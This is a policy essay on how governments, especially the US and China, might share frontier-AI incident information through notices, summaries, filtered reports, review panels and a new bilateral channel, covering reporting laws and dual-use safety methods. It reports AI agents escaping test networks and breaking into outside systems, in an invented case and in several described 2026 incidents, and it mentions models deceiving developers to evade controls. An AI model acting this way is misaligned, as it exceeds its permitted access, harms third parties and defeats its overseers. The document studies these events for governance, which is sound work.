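# Sharing information about frontier AI research with rival states: summaries, filtered reports and review panels

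## What is there to share, and what does it mean to share it without raw access?

Governments that oversee frontier AI, the most capable current AI systems, hold information about them that other governments want. Some of it would help everyone avoid accidents, some would help a competitor build the same systems sooner, and a single document often contains both kinds. Sharing such information with a rival means passing on the useful part while withholding the models, code and research records.

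Arms controllers have worked on problems of this kind since the Cold War. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory with agreed types of sensors. Governments have only just begun to do so for AI. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, but InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the announcement left open which incidents would count and what each side would share.

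An invented case shows why those details are hard to settle. To test how well its newest model can attack computer networks, a laboratory sets several hundred agents (copies of the model that plan and act on their own) to work on practice targets inside a closed test network. Some of the agents find a hole in the test network, reach the internet and break into a company that hosts software for customers around the world. They get in through a previously unknown flaw in a common piece of server software. The laboratory's monitoring misses this for three days. The engineers then shut the agents down and inform their government, which finds that the hosting company's customers include a hospital group and a ministry in a rival country, and that machines there run the same flawed software.

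The details of this case are invented, but a similar incident happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). In the invented case, the releasing state is the government that must decide what to tell its rival, the receiving state.

### Kinds of research output

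Frontier AI research output is anything that work on the most capable AI systems produces. A recipient could do very different things with different kinds of output.

| Kind of output | What a recipient gains |
|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) | The model itself, to run or alter without its developer |
| Algorithmic insights (training methods, design ideas) | A shorter and cheaper route to a comparable model |
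| Training data | The means to reproduce particular skills, and a view of what the developer chose to teach |
| Evaluation results | Knowledge of what a model can do and where it fails |
| Safety methods | Models that behave more reliably, which also makes them more useful |
| Forecasts | The releasing state's expectations, and a hint of which future models would be worth stealing |
| Incident records | Warning of a danger, and a view of which defences failed |

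*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats model weights and research ideas as the core sensitive information in AI, because whoever holds the weights can use and modify a model without the original developer's oversight. The items in the lower half of the table are more disputed, since most are dual-use, meaning they have both protective or civilian uses and harmful or military ones. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. It makes models safer and also makes them perform better.

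Evaluation results have a similar problem. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, a paper about government AI safety institutes (AISIs), Thurnherr (2025) argues that leaked results could steer a competitor towards research it would not otherwise have thought promising. Detailed evaluation methods are riskier to share, because testers have to draw a dangerous ability out of the model before they can measure it, and a full account of how they did so also serves as instructions for others.

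The incident record in the invented case fits in several rows of the table. It contains the flaw in the server software, which the receiving state needs to know about. It also contains an evaluation result, that this model can break into a commercial service unaided, and describes monitoring that failed for three days. That description would be useful to a foreign intelligence service planning to steal the weights.

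### From silence to raw access

The lowest level of sharing is to say nothing, but this doesn't guarantee that the receiving state stays ignorant. It can observe another state through satellites and intercepted signals, which arms controllers call national technical means, and its network defenders can read their own logs. In this case they would see an unexplained intrusion from abroad, and from the outside an accident during a test looks much like an attack. Private organizations can find traces too. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* reports that the research lab Transluce found, through its own investigation, that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website.

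Late discovery also gives a rival something to complain about. In September 2026 China's Ministry of State Security criticised how companies had responded when OpenAI agents took over a German programmers' wiki and used it as a message board. According to Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, the ministry complained that the companies involved had reportedly noticed within weeks but issued no specific public warning, and that similar activity then appeared on another platform.

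One step up, the releasing state can send a bare notice that an AI system developed there has caused a security incident that may affect networks in the receiving state, along with a contact. The receiving state learns roughly when to look and that the releasing state is willing to admit the incident. It can put its defenders on alert, but it cannot tell them what to fix. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant whom VOA interviewed about the US-China channel, thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a notice, but said both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents to them.

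A summary gives the receiving state an explanation that states conclusions briefly and leaves out the material behind them. In the invented case, it might be a page saying that agents escaped from a test and used a flaw in a named piece of software, that the laboratory has stopped them, and that it has found no sign that they entered machines in the receiving state. The receiving state can then patch the software, but it can't judge the last claim because it doesn't know whether the laboratory searched for a month or an afternoon.

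A filtered report is a fuller document from which officials have removed the kinds of detail specified by a rule. Here they might remove everything about the model's size and training, the agents' written reasoning, and the workings of the laboratory's monitoring, but keep the timeline, the internet addresses the agents used and the files they left behind. The receiving state can then use those details to search its own machines and find out whether the agents got in.

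A review panel sees more than the recipients do and tells them only its findings. Its members might read the full logs, interview the engineers and then report that the escape was accidental and that the filtered report omits nothing the receiving state needs for its defence. The receiving state learns very few new facts this way, but it gains a judgement from people who have seen material it may not see. Such review can be optional in two different ways. A state or developer may be free to refuse the panel entry, or free to ignore its findings.

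Supervised access lets the receiving state's own experts inspect material under certain conditions. They might read selected logs on the laboratory's machines, with an escort, and leave with notes that the hosts have cleared. But the hosts can't control what the experts remember about how the agents reasoned and how skilled they were. OpenAI did something similar after the Hugging Face break-in, when it let three outside researchers into its offices for a few days on terms it set itself, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Nuclear inspectors have a stricter device, the information barrier, which measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, often yes or no.

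Raw access means seeing or using the underlying material directly, such as by holding the weights, reading the code and full logs, or querying the model without restriction. With this access, the receiving state could replay the whole incident and keep the model. If it could only query the model, it could still train its own model on the answers to copy the original's abilities, a technique known as distillation.

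A government can use several levels of disclosure in turn, as OpenAI did publicly over the July incident. OpenAI (2026) published a first statement on 21 July and added to it as the investigation continued. On 26 August it released a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

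The ladder is ordered by how close anyone outside the releasing state comes to the raw material, and the recipient does not get more facts at every step. A panel's finding may be a paragraph long where the filtered report ran to thirty pages. In the invented case, the recipient has nearly everything that protects the hospital group once it has the filtered report. The panel adds grounds for believing that information, and the steps beyond the panel mostly teach the receiving state about the model. This division depends on the harm having come through an ordinary software flaw. If the problem had been a model that learned in training to hide its abilities from testers, the useful warning might lie in the training method itself, and it would be much harder for a filter to separate the warning from information about the model.

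### Allies, multilateral bodies and rivals

How much a government should share depends on who will receive it. Thurnherr sorts information by what the British and American institutes could safely give to an international network of their counterparts. She would share evaluation standards and definitions of an "incident" by default. She would decide case by case whether to share forecasts, detailed evaluation methods and the results of tests on released models. She would keep detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies and test results for unreleased models from the network, though a government might still give such material to a trusted ally.

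Her reason is that more recipients mean more chances of a leak. An ally has its own secrets at stake in the relationship, so carelessness would hurt it too. A multilateral body has many members, some of them on good terms with the rival, so a prudent government would write for it as though the rival were reading. When the rival is the recipient, the releasing state no longer estimates the odds of a leak to the rival, because the rival has the document from the start.

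There are still reasons to share information with a rival. An accident in one country can harm another, as the invented one did. Bucknall and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because a Soviet accident would have affected the United States too. Rivals also have common enemies, such as terrorists. *Superintelligence Strategy* rates the public release of weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction as possibly a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists could use the weights and nobody could recall them.

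Fear of a surprise breakthrough is another reason to share information. In his paper in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage warns that a state which believes its rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel that it has to strike first. Even a false belief could prompt a strike, so the state that is ahead has a reason to correct it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave a milder version of this motive in November 2026, when he said the new US-China dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

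The first argument against sharing is that it could shrink a state's lead. Bucknall and colleagues separate two worries that officials tend to conflate. Shared safety work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, or it might help the rival more than the sharer. A state that is ahead will worry about the second even if the first never happens. Disclosure can also show thieves what is worth stealing and attackers which defences are weak. Thurnherr adds that most of the secrets belong to companies, which may stop volunteering them if they see their government share them, at least where no law compels disclosure.

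These drawbacks make up the transparency-security trade-off: information that proves a state is behaving as it claims may also give the other side a military advantage. In the invented case, the full logs would be both the best proof that the break-in was an accident and the best guide to repeating it on purpose.

### The security dilemma, and two kinds of belief

In an arms race, each state builds up because the other does, and this can happen even if neither is an aggressor. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in 1978 in his account of the security dilemma, which Kreps and colleagues apply to AI. One state takes a step to protect itself. Its rival cannot tell whether the step is defensive, assumes the worst and builds up in turn. The first state takes this as confirmation of its fears. If each side also expects the other to be stronger next year, striking early can look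 rational.

Kreps thinks AI makes the problem worse because there is so little to count. Satellites can find missiles, but progress in AI is in datasets, private code and computing clusters. In the invented case, the laboratory had its agents attack practice targets to find out how dangerous they were. The receiving state sees a competitor rehearsing attacks with several hundred tireless hackers. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on the laboratory's purpose, which can't be established from log files.

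A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information or contact meant to reduce misperception, without limiting what either side may build. The name makes it easy to confuse trust, which is a belief about a rival's intentions, with confidence in a report, which is a belief that the particular document is true. Thurnherr treats the two as the same when she describes transparency as a confidence-building measure that earns trust. That does little harm between friendly institutes, but between rivals one belief can change without the other.

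Suppose, for illustration, that the receiving state thinks there is a 30% chance that the releasing state is dealing honestly. An honest government's report would be true 80% of the time, because its laboratory may have misled it. A scheming government's report would be true half the time, because the truth often suits it. Before any checking, the chance that the report is true is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 59%. The receiving state's defenders then search their logs for the addresses in the filtered report and find them where the report places them. Suppose this would happen 90% of the time if the report were true and 10% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, confidence in the report rises to 93%. Trust in the government that sent it rises only from 30% to 39%, because a scheming government might well have sent the same report.

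A receiving state might also be sure that its rival means no harm but still doubt the document, because the releasing state knows only what its laboratory has found so far. In September 2026, two months after it first disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was still reviewing what its agents had done on the internet and, CBS News reported, still notifying organisations whose systems they might have affected.

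## What do companies and governments already report about frontier AI, and to whom?

A laboratory has to notice an AI incident and report it to a government before that government can warn a rival. Laws in California, the European Union and China already require some of this reporting. Allied governments also test models together, and international groups of scientists publish assessments that anyone can read.

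*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange in which every party gives and receives information. Incident reporting is a one-way notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria. In the US-China agreement, the two governments promise both a dialogue for regular exchange and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue could succeed without the channel working, because the channel needs agreed criteria and someone on duty to receive the notice.

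The big American laboratories already share information with each other. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats to them, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum has tried out this sharing among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security, for example to detect attacks or improve tests. The Forum is also exploring exchanges with governments, though it warns that companies will hold back information if volunteering it can trigger a legal duty to report.

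### What companies must tell governments

These are the main legal duties as of December 2026. China's rule covers cybersecurity incidents in general, while the others are specific to AI.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
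| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | The state, which is creating an office for the purpose in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
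| China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | Cyberspace regulators or police, depending on the operator | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other network operators |

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow, and this matters more than its deadline. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

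In the invented case, several hundred agents broke into a hosting company, but nobody was hurt. The laboratory probably wouldn't have to report this to California unless the agents had also deceived it in this sense. Any report could be a few lines long, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of the model.

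Large developers also assess the catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They normally send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, but keep the full assessments to themselves. They may redact the safety documents they must publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

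After the governor signed the RAISE Act, New York's legislators amended it to be closer to California's law but kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Companies don't have to report incidents to New York under the act until January.

European law covers a wider range of events. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadlines in the table come from the code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, and they run from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

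If the laboratory in the invented case had signed the code, the five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would probably apply, assuming the model was already on the European market. The position of an unreleased model is less clear. The laboratory's monitoring missed the break-in for three days, so the AI Office would hear about it by the eighth day. The laboratory would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem. The final report would identify the root cause and the safeguards that failed, which is information a foreign intelligence service would want.

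China's cybersecurity measures require the operator of the affected network to report an incident. If the break-in had affected a Chinese hosting company severely enough to meet the measures' threshold, the company would have had four hours to tell its provincial regulator, even if it didn't know that AI agents were responsible. Separate Chinese rules on generative AI require providers to report unlawful content, which is a different problem from an escaped agent.

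### Whether those reports may go abroad

None of these laws requires anyone to tell a foreign government anything. SB 53 lets California officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government after weighing the risks to security and trade secrets, but it does not list foreign governments as recipients. The reports are exempt from public records requests, although from 2027 the emergency office must publish anonymised findings each year.

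The European Commission may give confidential information to regulators outside the EU if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality. A rival state's regulators would struggle to meet this condition. Under the code of practice, developers give the AI Office unredacted reports on each model's risks, except where national security laws that apply to them require redactions. The US government could therefore keep part of an American company's report from the EU, even though the EU is an ally.

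China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities explicitly prohibit people and organisations from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. If the laboratory in the invented case were Chinese, it could tell a foreign software company about the flaw in its server software, but it could not directly warn the foreign hospital group that uses the software. The Chinese government would have to decide whether to send that warning.

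The American rules leave a different gap. The federal government would have to be the one to notify Beijing, but the two state laws direct companies to report to state offices. California may forward a report to the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't require it to and sets no deadline.

### What allies and international bodies can see

Governments that test AI models have their own network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. China is not among its members, which are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

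The network has no right of its own to see company material. Its members jointly test the same models, compare methods and publish what they learned. Individual members get unpublished information through agreements with companies in their own countries. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test some models before release under such agreements. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. This shows that two close allies can examine an unreleased model together, but not that the other eight members saw the same material. Thurnherr's proposals would keep such results from those eight members.

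The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a much wider readership. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026, and governments including China's have nominated members of its advisory panel. The report assesses published research and documents that companies have chosen to release, and its contributors cannot require a company to hand over its logs. A rival government can therefore read a careful assessment of the evidence without learning any secrets.

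The United Nations has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and asked its 40 members to write a yearly summary of existing research on non-military AI. The panel has no power to inspect unpublished material either. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. China supports a central role for the UN in governing AI, so China and the United States disagree about the panel's value even though its reports contain nothing secret.

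Both bodies could still be useful to governments that want to exchange warnings, for example by helping rivals agree on what "loss of control" means before an incident occurs. But they publish about once a year, far too rarely to warn anyone about a break-in.

### How a warning to Australia ran late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Australia's account of the breach came out only after the separate Hugging Face attack in July, VOA reported, and OpenAI was still searching for other affected organisations in September.

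The delay began inside the company, before diplomats had anything to decide. An agent's visit to a portal takes up only a few lines in very large logs. Somebody has to find those lines, work out that the access was unauthorised, and identify the portal's owner. The owner might notice strange traffic sooner, but can rarely tell from the traffic alone that an AI agent sent it, or whose agent it was.

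A legal deadline would do little to shorten this part of the delay, because the American and European clocks start only when the developer discovers the incident or its model's part in it. Even then, SB 53 would probably not have required a report, since unauthorised access to a portal causes no bodily injury. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that regulators will get premature and unreliable reports if they set deadlines as though companies had already finished their analysis. A company can avoid this problem by saying in an early notice what it doesn't know yet.

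Australia was also an easy country to tell. It is an American ally and belongs to the testing network, so Washington had little reason to keep the breach from it. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, OpenAI's lawyers would probably have wanted to consult the US government before writing to the ministry. Officials would have wanted to know what else the agents had touched, and would have had to consider whether an admission could be used as evidence of an attack. Each step would have added to the delay that searching the logs had already caused.

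### From Geneva to the September agreement

The United States and China first tried to talk about such dangers under President Biden. He and Xi Jinping discussed AI near San Francisco in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese Foreign Ministry described the exchange as "in-depth, professional and constructive" (quoted in China Daily by Zhang, 2024).

Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a much less positive account. They said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, attributed this partly to Beijing's tendency to see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. He said Beijing also found extreme risks rather abstract because its companies were concentrating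 on using AI across the economy.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing was so uninterested in the most advanced systems. He told the Los Angeles Times that leaders of China's top laboratories openly complain about their shortage of computing power, and some have said they may never catch up with the Americans. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have understood the risks and still cared more about chips.

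The choice of delegates was also a problem at Geneva. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, cite those talks as a reason for each side to send both senior officials and real technical experts. They advise limiting talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and keeping export controls off the agenda.

These explanations lead to different expectations for 2026. After a summer in which agents broke into other people's systems, a government that had considered runaway AI too theoretical might change its mind, but one that had suspected a trap could believe the reports of those incidents and still suspect a trap.

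After the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration initially showed little interest in continuing the talks. That changed in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to break into computer systems alarmed both governments, according to the Los Angeles Times. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a Chinese spokesman said the two presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

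On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept export controls out of this proposal. That subject had taken over the earlier talks in Geneva. Both governments announced an agreement within a week, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington.

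### The American and Chinese texts

The two announcements are nearly identical on the central points. Each provides for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* prints the passages together, which makes the differences easy to see.

The most visible difference is that the White House text uses "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, but China's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference could matter if the wording ever has to define the channel's scope, because an "SI incident" could suggest one involving only the most powerful systems, even though the administration uses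 the term for AI in general.

The dates also differ slightly, with the next exchange due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that, according to China's Commerce Ministry, the first session had already taken place during the September trade talks. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, citing the US administration, calls the November talks the first. Both official texts refer to the "next" exchange, which fits the Chinese account better.

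The Commerce Ministry also placed the dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. The two men already meet and can speak for their leaders, but this arrangement ties AI safety to a trade dispute. The current trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027. If it lapsed and the trade teams stopped meeting, officials would need another way to keep the incident channel working. At the September summit, the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither has said how these would connect to the AI incident channel.

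The governments disagree more openly about where the talks should lead. Yeni Şafak reported that Guo Jiakun, the Chinese spokesman, called the talks an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone and repeated China's wish for the UN to have a central role. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, as writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A narrow exchange of warnings could survive this disagreement, but extending it into common rules or opening it to other countries would be harder.

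### Shenzhen and after

Officials tried to work out the details that autumn. In October, *王毅：中美有責共同發展、管控AI* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, cited a South China Morning Post report that China and the United States had stepped up consultations on incident notification and hoped to include AI among the results of their presidents' next meeting.

Bessent described the plan in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but he did not announce that it was in operation. Exchanging testing practices goes well beyond sending incident alerts and could be more sensitive, depending on how much each side reveals about its methods.

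Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department tightened controls on China's remote access to advanced chips. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. The US government had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times ran Bloomberg's report, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

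The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance.

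The only source for the most concrete commitment reported from Shenzhen is an American official's television interview. The commitment concerns military decisions and includes no staff or rules for the incident channel.

### What the channel still lacks

The governments have not published what would trigger a notice. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" might mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Analysts have suggested thresholds that would produce different results.

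Paul Triolo, the consultant, thinks an agent's unauthorised access to websites would be a likely trigger for a notice, so in the invented case he would probably expect one on the day the laboratory discovered the break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. On that view, the break-in might not require a notice if the hospital group's machines kept running. Bessent's original test, a possible threat to national security, would leave the decision largely to the official judging it.

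The governments have also not named the offices responsible. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He lead the dialogue, but they are unlikely to monitor incidents themselves. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. The two kinds of incident would therefore need different routes, and someone would have to choose between them within minutes.

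It is also not known what a notice must contain. It might be a bare notice or include as much detail as a filtered report. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as quoted by The Straits Times, that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not making a deliberate attack. If the notice said only that the intrusion was an accident, the recipient would have to take the sender's word just when it had reason to suspect an attack.

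Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements also didn't specify what would happen after an alert. The recipient might have to reply within a set time or might not have to reply at all, and the sender might have to provide further updates. Officials may have settled some of this privately, but companies and hospitals can't prepare for the procedure until they know what it is.

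Triolo proposes that each government set up domestic reporting before the two agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Otherwise, a laboratory could keep a break-in to itself, and its government could unknowingly give a wrong answer when a rival asks.

Domestic and international reporting thresholds also have to be compatible. Suppose the United States promised to notify China whenever an American company's agent entered a Chinese system without permission. SB 53 requires companies to report only much more serious events, so the US government would have no dependable way to learn of the incidents it had promised to report. Companies might volunteer the information, and after the summer of 2026 some probably would, but keeping the promise would then depend on the goodwill of companies that hadn't made it.

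Even if every company obeys the law, the Chinese government could learn of an attack before the US government does. Suppose the break-in in the invented case had been serious enough to fall under SB 53, and the affected hospital group was in China. The laboratory notices after three days and has another 15 to tell California, so the state might not hear until the eighteenth day, and the federal government later still. If the hospital group counted as critical infrastructure and detected the intrusion itself, it would have one hour to tell the Chinese authorities. China could then be the first to use the channel, to ask about an attack that nobody in the US government had heard of.

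## Which information can a state share without strengthening a rival?

Suppose the government in the invented case has heard about the break-in, wants to warn its rival, and must decide what to put in the warning. Many methods make AI both safer and more capable, so a rule of sharing what improves safety and keeping back what improves capability would not settle every case.

### Safety methods with other uses

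*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, gives three examples, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. This technique trains a model towards whatever answers people prefer, so it could instil Communist Party ideology as readily as a commitment to freedom and equality.

Tests of hacking ability have a more direct military use. Such a test consists of tasks and a way to score attempts at them, and a developer can use both to train a model to hack better.

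RAND's last example is mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers. Researchers pursue it mainly to gather evidence that a system is safe enough for its purpose. In a few cases their discoveries have also inspired changes to the basic building blocks of AI systems, which made the systems more efficient but no safer. Greater efficiency helps developers who are short of chips, as Chinese companies are under American export controls.

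Bucknall and colleagues give the example of the phrase "think step by step". Language models did much better on many tasks when their instructions included it. The phrase helps testers find the upper limit of what a model can do, and some developers have since added it to the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

Some of these side effects are easier to foresee than others. An official can predict that a test of hacking ability could also help to train that ability, but reviewers of an interpretability paper cannot know which of its findings someone will use to build a cheaper model two years later.

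RAND accepts that sharing a discovery may matter less if Chinese researchers would soon make it anyway, but argues that a lead of even a few months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. This argument is strongest for methods that are hard to rediscover. If a Chinese laboratory would find a training trick within six weeks, withholding it gains the United States six weeks at most, and the country gives up any safety benefit of sharing it during that time.

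### Nuclear locks and better brakes

Advocates of sharing safety technology with a rival often cite permissive action links, the nuclear locks whose basic designs the United States shared with the Soviet Union. Both countries had an interest in avoiding an accident, and Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions of the lock were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

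RAND adds that American and Soviet experts already had a history of dealing with each other. The United States had no such history with China or Pakistan, which made it harder to share the locks with them even though other circumstances tended to favour it. American policymakers also feared that better control over its weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them at a higher state of readiness, which might have raised the overall risk even if each weapon was safer.

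RAND has the same worry about AI, and compares it to a driver who goes faster after getting better seatbelts and brakes. If China's systems became more reliable, its government and companies would be more likely to use them in weapons and critical infrastructure. That could make China a stronger competitor. It could also put slightly safer but still unreliable systems in places where a failure might start a military crisis or cause an accident that spreads across borders.

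In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. He says that if a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. But this leaves out the possibility that a rival would use a safer system more. Suppose "25 percent safer" means a quarter fewer accidents each time someone uses the system. If the rival then used it a third more often, it would have as many accidents as before, since 0.75 × 4/3 = 1. Any larger increase in use would lead to more accidents than before.

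This depends on whether poor safety is holding the rival back. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), Knight and Singer cite US government research on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Standard tricks for getting round safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American systems. Weak safeguards evidently didn't stop DeepSeek from releasing its models for wide use, so better ones might only have reduced the harm. Armed forces have more reason to wait until a system is reliable, so RAND's objection is more convincing for military systems.

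The comparison with nuclear locks is also weaker for safety methods that change the model itself, such as training from human feedback. American officials could describe the lock without describing the warhead, but it is hard to explain this kind of training without explaining something about how to build the model. A filter that checks a model's answers before users see them is more like a lock, because it sits outside the model.

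### Sorting information into tiers

Thurnherr asks two questions about any item that would be useful to share within the network of government testing institutes. Does it include sensitive or proprietary research? Could a leak advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security? If both answers are no, she proposes that the institutes share the item by default. If either answer is a clear yes, they should keep it from the network. If neither is a clear yes but some doubt remains, they should decide case by case.

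| Tier | What falls in it |
|---|---|
| "No Brainers": share by default | Lessons about running an institute, including research plans; evaluation standards; risk management standards; software for running evaluations; definitions of an AI incident |
| "Gray Area": decide case by case | Preliminary safety and evaluation research; risk estimates and capability forecasts; detailed evaluation methods; results of tests run after a model's release; results of tests run before release, once the model is out |
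| "High Trust": keep from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally | Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies; results of tests run before release, while the model is still unreleased; access to unreleased models; weights, private datasets, algorithmic secrets and detailed knowledge of how a company develops its models |

An item can move from one tier to another over time. Test results from an unreleased model might reveal to competitors what is coming and damage the developer's trust in the institute, so Thurnherr would keep them from the network. Once the developer releases the model, the same results move into the grey area, because outsiders can run their own tests and the results reveal less.

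The amount of detail matters too. Thurnherr would withhold a full report of a cyber incident because it could show thieves where a company is vulnerable, but she thinks a less detailed version might be suitable for the network. A forecast that models will get better at hacking within a year reveals very little, but it would reveal much more if it named the training method the forecasters expected to cause the improvement.

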